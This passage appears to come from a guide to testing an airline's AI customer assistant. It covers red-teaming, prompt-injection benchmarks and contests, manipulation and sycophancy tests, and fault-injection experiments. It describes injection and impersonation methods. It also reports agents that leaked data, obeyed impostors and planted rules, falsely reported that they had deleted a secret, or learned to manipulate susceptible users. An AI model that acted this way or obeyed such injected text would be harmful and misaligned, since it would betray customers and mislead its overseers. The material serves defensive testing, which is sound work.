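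Attackers do not seem to have exploited this on a large scale. Of 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one with malware. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, and more than half of those were one character away from the name of a real package. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several suppliers' models at once. The overlap also weakens a common check for hallucination, asking a second model whether it agrees, because two models that learned from the same web pages may make the same mistake.

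### What each method catches

Removing a passage from the library or making a tool return nothing is already a form of fault injection. It complements the other methods, because each is good at finding different kinds of hallucination:

| Kind of hallucination | Red-teaming | Sampling real questions | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a common question | Finds examples but gives no rate | Gives the rate | Adds little |
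| Agreement with a false premise | Finds it with tailored questions | Finds it only if customers hold the false belief | Adds little |
| Made-up answer where the library has none | Finds it if the tester knows the gaps | Shows which gaps customers run into | Creates gaps in known places |
| Answer from an outdated document | Finds it if the tester knows the old rules | Can miss it if the staff consult the same document | Plants a known conflict |
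| Invented source, package or web address | Finds it by asking for many of them | Gives the rate if somebody checks every name | Adds little |
| Concealed failure of a tool | Finds it only if a tool happens to fail | Rarely meets it | Produces it on demand |

Fault injection is most clearly useful for testing whether an assistant conceals a tool failure. If the policy search fails in one conversation out of 1,000, a random sample of 400 conversations has a one-in-three chance of including such a failure. Fault injection can produce 50 failures in an afternoon. If the assistant makes up an answer in 20 of them, its rate of made-up answers is 40% while the search is down, but these cases make up only about four in 10,000 conversations overall. The airline needs both figures, because an outage can affect every customer who is online at the time.

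Sampling also needs more and more questions to find each new kind of failure once the common ones have been found. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that an application with fixed tasks, documents and tools tends to fail in a few recurring ways. They propose that the number of kinds discovered grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Under their cautious estimate of the growth rate, finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. The airline's sample of 400 questions produced 30 wrong answers, so on that estimate, finding five more kinds would take about 450 wrong answers, or 6,000 questions at the same error rate.

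Arbuzov and colleagues assume the logarithmic rule. They base its growth rate on the number of categories in published lists of errors, and say that it has yet to be tested directly by counting new kinds of error as testing proceeds. If the rule is roughly right, the airline should use a moderate sample to measure the common failures, then search for rare ones by red-teaming and fault injection, starting with those that would cost the airline the most. The rule also applies only while the application stays the same, because a new fare type, tool or document collection can introduce kinds of failure that the earlier sample could not have contained.

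## Testing for manipulation of the system and by the system

In the hallucination tests, testers assume that the customer asks in good faith and that the assistant is trying to inform her. But a fraudster may write text that makes the assistant act for him, or the assistant may steer a customer towards a choice that benefits the airline more than her. Testers have fairly mature methods for the first problem but much weaker ones for the second.

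### How attackers manipulate an assistant

A prompt injection can be direct, typed into the chat, or indirect, such as an instruction hidden in a booking's special-requests field. A customer can also use persuasion instead of a planted instruction, arguing, pleading or complaining over many turns until the assistant gives way. An impersonator claims to be someone whose orders the assistant should follow, such as a supervisor.

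A filter that blocks incoming text resembling an attack can miss prompt injection, because an attack can have the same wording as a legitimate instruction. For example, a note in a booking that asks for a refund of the seat fee may come from a member of staff recording a decision or from a passenger who wants the refund. The two notes differ in who wrote them and what that person may authorise. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems, not a bug that developers can fix, because a model receives instructions and data as one text.

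Filters still stop many attacks, but they can also stop legitimate work, which a tester who reports only blocked attacks will miss. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the filter PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. In a smaller test, *CT0* (2026) found that a guard cut successful attacks from 16 to four out of 64, and completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another version of the guard, two attacks succeeded and 22 tasks were completed, so the amount of legitimate work lost varies a lot.

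### A test with a harmless target

An injection test needs a legitimate task, a planted instruction, an action the instruction is meant to trigger, and a check of whether the assistant took that action and whether it still finished the task. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 such scenarios at Google DeepMind for *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the booking system's reply contains planted text meant to make the assistant record health readings. A program counts the attack as successful only if the assistant calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

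Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless targets, such as recording health readings. A model may refuse to delete a user's files because it recognises the danger, yet follow a less alarming instruction from the same source. A harmless target tests whether the model follows the wrong person's instructions, separately from what it knows about security. Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. However, these tests may overstate how often a plainly criminal instruction would work, so the airline should also test real refund requests on the copy of its service.

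Suppose a customer asks the airline assistant about the baggage allowance on her booking. The tester has planted an instruction in the special-requests field to search the policy library for the rules on musical instruments, which her question does not require. The tester runs the conversation 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it:

| Outcome | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
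|---|---|---|
| Question answered, no stray search | 92 | 70 |
| Question answered, stray search | 0 | 9 |
| Question not answered, no stray search | 8 | 18 |
| Question not answered, stray search | 0 | 3 |

The attack success rate is 12%. In nine of the 12 successes, the customer got her answer and would have noticed nothing wrong. The instruction also did damage when it did not trigger the search, because the assistant left 21 questions unanswered instead of eight.

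Attackers can try to succeed without the user noticing. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examined injections designed to make the agent return to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. On Llama 3.3 70B, this attack succeeded about as often as an older one, but the agent completed 11.4 percentage points more of the users' tasks. Testers need the tool log to catch such attacks.

An attack success rate of zero can also mislead. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt. In the logs, however, the model often put off financial actions because the request left out details, so it had not necessarily recognised the attacks. The researchers added a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification. They also counted attempts at the harmful action that had wrong or missing details, which the usual strict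 criterion ignores. For example, a refund request with a mistyped booking number fails, but it still shows that the model followed the attacker's instructions.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, released in 2024, is the most widely used benchmark for this kind of test. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack, and pairs ordinary tasks with planted instructions that have openly malicious goals. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) describes has 949 pairs, 560 of them in the workspace. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), a program determines whether an attack succeeded by checking the tool calls and the final state of the simulated world, not what the assistant says.

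Recent models do well against AgentDojo's stock attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried one of these attacks on two current models in the banking setting, with 20 pairs for each, and neither model carried out the attacker's goal. With only 20 attempts per model, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. When the study put a gateway between the models and the bank, the gateway blocked seven tool calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and password changes, so the models were less resistant than the zero success rate suggests. However, the gateway also refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and completed tasks fell from 100% to 80%.

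*AutoDojo*, which generates new attacks in response to the defence, got past PIGuard and DeepSeek-v4-Pro in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in the banking setting. Both rates are higher than the stock attack achieved with no filter. Success also depended on the wording of the user's request. With the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking setting, the generated attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the choice of action open and 13.9% when it fully specified the action. The airline's testers should therefore try open-ended requests such as "sort out my trip" as well as specific ones such as asking for a baggage limit.

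Suppliers' prompt-injection results are difficult to compare. VentureBeat found in mid-2026 that Anthropic published results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI published a single score for known attacks against one kind of use. Meta published results on the AgentDojo benchmark, and Google published none. An airline choosing between models would have to run the same test on each.

### The public attack competitions

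Fixed attacks become outdated, so AI companies and government institutes have also paid the public to invent new ones. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the largest competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first round of a recurring contest on indirect injection.

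| | Spring 2025 | First indirect-injection round |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

Every model failed at least once in both contests. Based on the totals, just over 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest. The spring 2025 report gives a higher overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of messages. Measured by session, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest for actions that the agent's rules forbade, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%. These results suggest that the airline's booking fields are a greater risk than its chat window.

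In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most attacks had to pass two checks to count as successful: a program confirmed the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final reply concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on the reply. If an attack makes an airline lose $200, the loss is the same whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the airline should count all harmful actions.

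Attackers in this contest could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call to target. Real attackers rarely know so much. But each attack had only one turn to work, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

Researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A tester with a limited budget should therefore start with attacks that have worked on a strong model. One family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests a general weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions.

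*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that contests are most useful against models that already resist known attacks. But these contests are getting harder to run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August. By autumn, according to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks carried over from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes, aimed at complete agents as companies deploy them. Its chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the best models. If skilled attackers stop competing, success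 rates will fall partly because the remaining contestants are weaker.

### More attempts and stronger attackers

The success rate for a single attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark from late 2025, strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard, so the airline needs a rate for each scenario as well as an average.

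An agent's vulnerability also depends on where it works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, although added safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. Newer models are more robust, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but that result covers only the attacks in the benchmark. Willison (2026) similarly notes that a more sophisticated attacker could still succeed in a public challenge where some 6,000 attempts had failed.

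Published defences have fared badly once attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, trained attacking models and human contestants, and most of the success rates rose above 90%. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers assumed a determined attacker with plenty of computing power, so these rates don't predict how often an average attacker would succeed.

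Kurakin and colleagues measured how much the attacker's ability matters. For each of 100 scenarios, they used 16 AI agents that shared notes and promising attempts, with a limit of 320 attempts per scenario. Weaker Gemini models never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts on any scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. A tester who used only the weaker attackers for 150 attempts would therefore have found no successful attacks. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood the attacks in only one scenario. Google had switched off the separate filters that normally protect the Gemini models, so the Gemini figures describe the models and not the finished products.

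### "Agents of Chaos"

Benchmarks and contests give the attacker a fixed target and a few turns. For *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues let 20 AI researchers interact for two weeks with live agents that had email accounts, files, lasting memory and access to a group chat. Six agents, built on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, could run commands on their own machines without restriction. Each had an owner, but most of the attacks came from other people. Despite its name, the study is red-teaming rather than chaos engineering, because the researchers did not predict a steady state or inject faults to disprove it.

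Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases of failure, one of them from after the two weeks. Several involved people the agents had no reason to obey:

- **Leaked data:** One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed it when asked for the full email that contained it.
- **Impersonation:** An agent spotted a false owner in a channel where it had already dealt with him, but accepted him in a new private channel and deleted its own memory and settings at his request.
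- **Pressure:** An agent had named a researcher in a public post without consent. He rejected each apology as inadequate, and the agent went from removing his name to promising to leave the server.
- **Planted rules:** An agent saved a link to a shared document of rules that an outsider could edit. It later followed his additions, removing people from the chat and trying to get other agents to shut down.
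- **Waste:** Two agents, told to reply to each other, kept talking for at least nine days.

Some agents also reported success when they had failed. One said it had deleted a secret after wiping its own email settings, but the message was still in the mailbox.

The agents behaved safely in five other cases. They rejected disguised instructions in encoded text and images, refused to forge an email's sender, and would not alter stored emails directly. One agent warned another that a researcher was making suspicious requests, and the two agreed on a stricter policy. They also rejected an email from someone posing as their owner. Shapira and colleagues consider this last success fragile because the agents checked the story by asking the chat account that the email said had been stolen.

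The study gives no failure rates. The researchers looked for single convincing examples, did not record every failed attempt, and used early software that often broke down. The study is useful for the kinds of failure it found, several of which a one-turn test would miss because they depend on a relationship or a memory. More recent models may fail in the same ways. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mythos 5.1 resists indirect injection better than before but is relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

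The airline can turn these cases into repeatable tests. For impersonation, the tester makes the same refund request as a customer who claims to be a supervisor, as the same customer in a new conversation, and through a real supervisor's login. Only the login should change the assistant's response. For pressure, the tester prepares a fixed series of complaints and records the turn, if any, at which the assistant offers more than the rules allow. Testing with single messages is a poor substitute for such a series. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, which sells security products, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models and found that the models ranked in a different order on single messages than in longer conversations.

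### When the user is the victim

Penetration testing has no equivalent for manipulation by the system, because the victim is the user and there is no break-in to find. The assistant can also manipulate a user without lying, unlike in the earlier example, where it invented a deadline for a voucher. Suppose the airline owes a customer $300 in cash for a cancelled flight. The assistant mentions a $300 voucher first, says truthfully that it arrives sooner, praises her for being flexible, and explains the cash option only after she has asked about it twice. Every sentence is accurate and no tool call breaks a rule, but the order and emphasis of the whole conversation harm her by steering her towards the voucher.

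Testers therefore need to compare the customer's choice with the one she would have made after a neutral explanation of both options, or ask whether she still endorses her choice after reading that explanation. Persuasion alone does not count as manipulation, since an assistant helps a customer when it persuades her to change a plan that would make her miss her connection.

### Tests for flattery and dark patterns

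Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A simple test for it works like a metamorphic test. The tester asks whether a delay qualifies for compensation, once as a customer who is sure that it does and once as a customer who doubts it. The answer must be the same both times, though the tone may differ. As with false premises, the tester needs cases where the customer is right and cases where she is wrong.

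*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. It traced part of the problem to training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy, since users may rate flattery highly.

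Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they did not intend, such as a hidden "cancel" button. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested for conversational versions with 660 prompts in six categories, including favouring the developer's own products, encouraging users to keep chatting, and changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to edit it. Across 14 models, language-model judges found a dark pattern in 48% of replies on average. That average depends heavily on which categories are included. Altered meaning appeared in 79% of the relevant replies but sycophancy in only 13%, and one category, harmful content, is not really manipulation. Because the prompts were written to invite these behaviours, the 48% figure does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

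Testers can easily repeat both kinds of test after every change, but the tests mostly score one reply at a time, so they would probably miss the problem in the voucher conversation, where each reply looks reasonable on its own.

### Simulated users

To test whole conversations, testers can have a second language model play the customer. They give it a situation, a goal and a temperament, such as a tired parent who is owed $300 and wants to get home. They then run hundreds of conversations with two versions of the assistant and count how many customers end up with a voucher, how many learn about the cash they were owed, and how many turns that took. Varying the customer's age, confidence or fluency in English can reveal whether the assistant presses some people harder than others.

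Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. At that rate, a test on a random sample of 100 users would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users, and so could miss the manipulation.

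The main weakness is that simulated customers may behave differently from real ones. They do not get tired or need the money, they may be unusually patient or agreeable, and they may be swayed by phrases that would not sway a person. The simulation is therefore much better at showing what the assistant says to different customers than what real customers would do as a result.

### Trials with people

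Testing whether an assistant affects people requires human participants. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of an assistant and compare their beliefs or choices afterwards. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

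In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This suggests that a company that rewards persuasion may also get more false claims, although changing somebody's mind is not in itself manipulation.

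These trials measured stated attitudes and intentions, mostly after brief contact, among people who knew they were in a study, so they cannot show what happens to a customer over a year. Researchers also have to limit the harm to participants and tell them the truth afterwards, so they cannot reproduce the worst cases. Trials also need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in voucher acceptance from 30% to 35%, the airline would need nearly 1,400 people in each group, too many to recruit for every change to the system prompt.

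### How much the tests cover

For manipulation of the system, the airline can at least list each text channel and target action it has tested, the number of attempts and the strength of the attacker. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack. The airline's testers should reserve the strongest attacker available for the routes that lead to refunds.

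There is no comparable list for manipulation by the system, because any choice a customer makes with the assistant's help could be affected. The airline can start with the few decisions where its interests conflict with the customer's, such as choosing between cash and a voucher, buying extras and cancelling. Even there, an average can hide the customers who are harmed most. If the assistant manipulated only the most susceptible 2% of customers, and made half of them take a voucher they would otherwise have refused, overall acceptance would rise by one percentage point. A trial with 1,400 people in each group would almost certainly miss that. The airline would have a better chance of finding it by reading the conversations of customers who accepted a voucher and later complained, then testing the assistant with simulated customers in the same circumstances.

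## Designing a fault-injection experiment

Most of the airline's tests so far depend on what somebody writes to the assistant. Other failures start when a component breaks. The booking system times out, the policy search returns nothing, or the payment service pays a refund but its confirmation never arrives. Testers can cause these faults on purpose, but a bad answer after a fault proves little by itself, because the assistant sometimes gives bad answers anyway. A chaos experiment tests whether the fault made the difference. For the airline, it has seven steps:

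1. Choose a steady state that covers correct outcomes as well as uptime.
2. Write down a prediction, including how much worse the results may get.
3. Choose the fault, where it occurs and how long it lasts.
4. Limit the blast radius and decide when to stop.
5. Run the same tasks with and without the fault.
6. Compare the results.
7. Remove the fault, restore the system and check that the steady state has returned.

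### Steady state and prediction

Response times and completed chats are not enough to show that an assistant is working, because it can keep answering promptly after losing its policy library. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* warns of a similar problem when another team changes a data format or an approval arrives late. Every component responds and monitoring looks healthy, but the outcome is wrong. The airline's steady state might be that in 95% of test tasks, the booking and payment databases end in the right state and the assistant tells the customer everything she needs to know. It should also include a limit on response time.

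The right outcome depends on the fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of error. After a temporary failure, the agent should usually repeat the call. If the error names a bad value, the agent should correct it and call again. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. The fourth kind, an ambiguous error such as a missing file, has no single correct response. When the refund service is down all day, for example, an assistant succeeds if it explains the problem and passes the customer to a member of staff, even though the customer has no refund yet.

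AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends stating in advance which fallback should take over, how much loss of service is acceptable, and how long recovery should take. The airline might predict that if the first booking lookup fails, the success rate will fall by less than ten percentage points, nobody will receive two refunds, and normal service will return within five minutes of the fault ending.

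### The fault catalogue

Testers can classify a fault by its place, its kind and its persistence. The table gives airline examples for the first two. The last row assumes that the assistant hands complicated refunds to a second agent.

| Place | Crash | Delay | Omission | Wrong value | Changed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model response | Server error instead of a reply | Reply takes 30 seconds | Reply stops mid-sentence | Tool call with the wrong booking number | Tool call that the software cannot read |
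| Tool result | Booking system returns an error | Lookup exceeds its time limit | Booking record arrives without the fare type | $180 fare appears as $108 | June 12 appears as 12/06 |
| Retrieval | Policy search is unavailable | Passages arrive late | Relevant passage is missing | Last year's policy appears | Fee table arrives as jumbled text |
| Memory | Notes are unavailable | Notes arrive after the first reply | Latest note is missing | Another customer's note appears | Note loses its date and author |
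| Messages between agents | Second agent is unavailable | Handover arrives late | Handover lacks the evidence for the refund | Handover names the wrong customer | Second agent cannot read a renamed field |

Published tools cover different parts of this table. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes injecting faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) includes outdated context and contradictory evidence. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes creating a fault inside the model by flipping two bits in one of its weights, which an airline cannot do if it rents its model.

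A fault may happen once, come and go, or last until somebody repairs it, and this determines whether retrying helps. Some tools offer other patterns. AgentChaos, for example, can make the first three calls fail before service recovers. If each call to the booking system has an independent 20% chance of failing, three calls in a row will all fail less than 1% of the time. In a real outage, however, one failure makes the next much more likely, so an experiment with independent faults overstates how well retrying works. *ChaosLLM* left each fault in place for the whole run, so it cannot show how well an agent retries after a brief interruption.

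The injected error should match the real service's wording and appear where the real error would in the model's input. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that the same error text could lead to different actions depending on how the model received it. In one variation, they kept the failed call in the conversation and added a message that restated the error and said what to do. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. An injector that adds a helpful sentence missing from the real error could therefore hide a problem as large as the one the airline is looking for.

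### Choosing a realistic mix

The overall success rate under faults depends on the mix of faults. Suppose the assistant succeeds 95% of the time after a timeout but only 40% of the time when retrieval returns an outdated policy. The overall rate is 89.5% if nine in ten faults are timeouts, but 67.5% if only half are. Neither figure predicts much about real service unless the mix of faults tested resembles the mix in the airline's own incidents.

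A new assistant has no incident log, so its testers may have to use problem reports from other systems. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public collections of tool software. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix, but the researchers warn that public reports overstate the share of persistent, reproducible failures.

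The airline's own log would also be biased, because it would contain only the faults somebody noticed. An outage sets off an alarm, while an outdated policy page may mislead customers for months. The testers should run each important fault often enough to measure its effect separately, then weight the results by how common they think each fault is. AWS also advises adding a test after every incident.

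### Refunds and other irreversible actions

Suppose the payment service pays a $180 refund and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The assistant receives the same timeout it would if the refund had not been paid. If it tries again, the airline may pay twice, and if it tells the customer that the refund failed, it gives her false information.

The testers shouldn't reproduce this with the real payment service, because every trial might pay out real money. They need a simulated service that can pay the refund, lose the reply, and reset between runs. It should also handle repeated requests as the real service does. Some payment services are idempotent, meaning they recognise a repeated request by its identifying code and pay only once.

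The simulated service must keep its own record of payments, because the assistant's log cannot show a payment whose confirmation never arrived. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) used this kind of record to test several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. When replies were late or missing, a simpler version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full version never did. In 200 other trials with crashes or repeated requests, the simpler version repeated the action in 117 and the full version in none.

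When Xu switched off the step that checks the target's records after a crash, no action happened twice, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. Xu replayed requests that models had written earlier, so these trials tested the surrounding software but not a model's decision to try again, and the airline needs to test both.

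### Limiting the blast radius

Most of these experiments should run on the copy of the service, with simulated payments. AWS likewise recommends running them outside the live service, at least once a month. Netflix, by contrast, has traditionally experimented on real traffic. The airline could later run a small live experiment with a fault that is unlikely to harm customers, such as a one-second delay in the policy search.

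Netflix's safeguards are a useful model for fault-injection experiments. According to *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), experiments run only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and stop automatically if they harm customers too much. Concurrent experiments together can affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region, and none may run while engineers are moving traffic away from a region in trouble.

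In an example from *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017), an engineer sends 0.15% of requests to a group with the fault and 0.15% to a control group for 30 minutes. At Netflix's scale, that provides plenty of data. If an airline assistant handled 20,000 conversations a day, spread evenly, each group would receive fewer than one conversation on average in that time. The airline would have to run the experiment for longer or expose more customers, which is another reason to do most of the testing on the copy.

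### Running and comparing matched trials

Each task should run with and without the fault, using the same starting point, messages, data, model version and settings. The control runs should also pass through the injector, set to change nothing, so that any side effects of the injector appear in both groups. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Messages Go Wrong* to study faults in messages between agents. They also checked whether each planned fault had reached its target, and excluded from the analysis the 318 of 16,200 cases in which it had not.

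Zhou and colleagues take only the tasks that succeeded in the control run and measure the share that fail with the fault. This avoids blaming the fault for failures on tasks that were already too hard. But if an assistant succeeds in 95% of runs on every task, about 5% of the runs with the fault would have failed even without it. The airline should therefore also compare two sets of control runs to see how much they differ by chance.

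A comparison of this kind would help interpret a result from Seyedghorban and colleagues. They delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was under seven seconds. A few very long runs probably raised the average, and some of them might have been just as long without the delay.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the success rate with faults divided by the rate without them, so a fall from 95% to 85% gives a score of 0.89. This score is convenient for comparing assistants but does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Iannillo separates crashes, timeouts and error messages from wrong answers given without warning. The airline should also count duplicate payments and unnecessary handovers. Ten unnecessary handovers lower the success rate as much as ten false answers,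 but the false answers are likely to cost more.

### Restoring the system

Switching off the injector may not end the fault's effects. During the experiment, the assistant may have saved a note that refunds are unavailable, and it could repeat this to the same customer a week later. On the copy, the testers should reset the databases, delete the memory notes and clear any stored search results. They should then rerun some control tasks and record how long the system takes to return to its steady state. On the live service, they can't simply erase customers' notes, so before the experiment starts they need a way to find and correct the affected ones.

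### ReliabilityBench, a worked example

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs, altered requests and injected faults. It has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checks the final state of the simulated database, for example whether Bob has a confirmed booking on the cheapest flight from London to Paris.

The main measure is pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If each run succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, pass^k is 81% for two runs and 43% for eight. A more common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one run succeeds, which is 99% for two runs. Pass@k suits a programmer who can choose the best of several attempts, but an airline needs every customer's conversation to go well.

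The average pass^k over a set of tasks also depends on how failures are spread across them. If half the tasks always succeed and half always fail, the ordinary success rate and pass^2 are both 50%. If every task succeeds half the time, the ordinary rate is still 50%, but pass^2 is 25%.

Gupta extends the measure to a surface:

*R*(*k*, ε, λ) = the average pass^k over all tasks, with requests altered at level ε and faults injected at level λ

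*R*(1, 0, 0) is therefore an ordinary benchmark score. At ε = 0.1, the requests use synonyms, different date formats or a different order of constraints. At ε = 0.2, they may also contain paraphrases, irrelevant details or mid-task corrections. At λ = 0.2, faults affect about 17.5% of tool calls. Gupta measured three levels of ε and two of λ, with *k* = 2, so the measured surface has six points.

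Before each tool call, the injector works as follows:

1. It draws a random number to decide whether a fault occurs and which type.
2. If there is no fault, it runs the tool normally.
3. If the fault is recoverable, such as a brief timeout, it returns an error without running the tool.
4. For other faults, it runs the tool and alters the result, for example by changing its format.

In this design, a timeout always means the action did not happen, so repeating it is safe. The benchmark therefore cannot detect an agent that pays a second refund because the first confirmation went missing. Each retry also gets a new random draw, so the benchmark does not reproduce a lasting outage.

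Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in 1,280 runs. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on the most heavily altered ones. GPT-4o's rates were within two percentage points of Gemini's at every level of alteration, but it cost 82 times as much.

The paper also gives pass² for Gemini as 96.88% with no alterations or faults and 84.0% with both. Each point on the surface should come from 40 pairs of runs, so pass² should be a multiple of 2.5%, but neither figure is. The first corresponds to 155 successes in 160 single runs, so it is probably an ordinary success rate.

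Gupta also injected different types of fault separately, in 80 runs each. The agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts and 75 with rate limits, which restrict how often a program may call a service. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but if the two faults were equally harmful, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

### Do simpler agents recover better?

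Gupta compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and calling tools, with Reflexion agents, which also review their failures and revise their approach. Faults reduced the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better under stress.

A standard test divides the gap by the size of gap that chance would typically produce. Together, the two designs recovered from 73 of 99 faults, or 73.7%, so:

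*z* = (0.809 − 0.673) / √[0.737 × 0.263 × (1/47 + 1/52)] ≈ 1.5

By convention, researchers look for a *z* of at least 1.96. If the designs recovered equally well, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, would occur about 13% of the time. The evidence is probably weaker than this calculation indicates, because it treats every fault as independent, although several may come from the same task.

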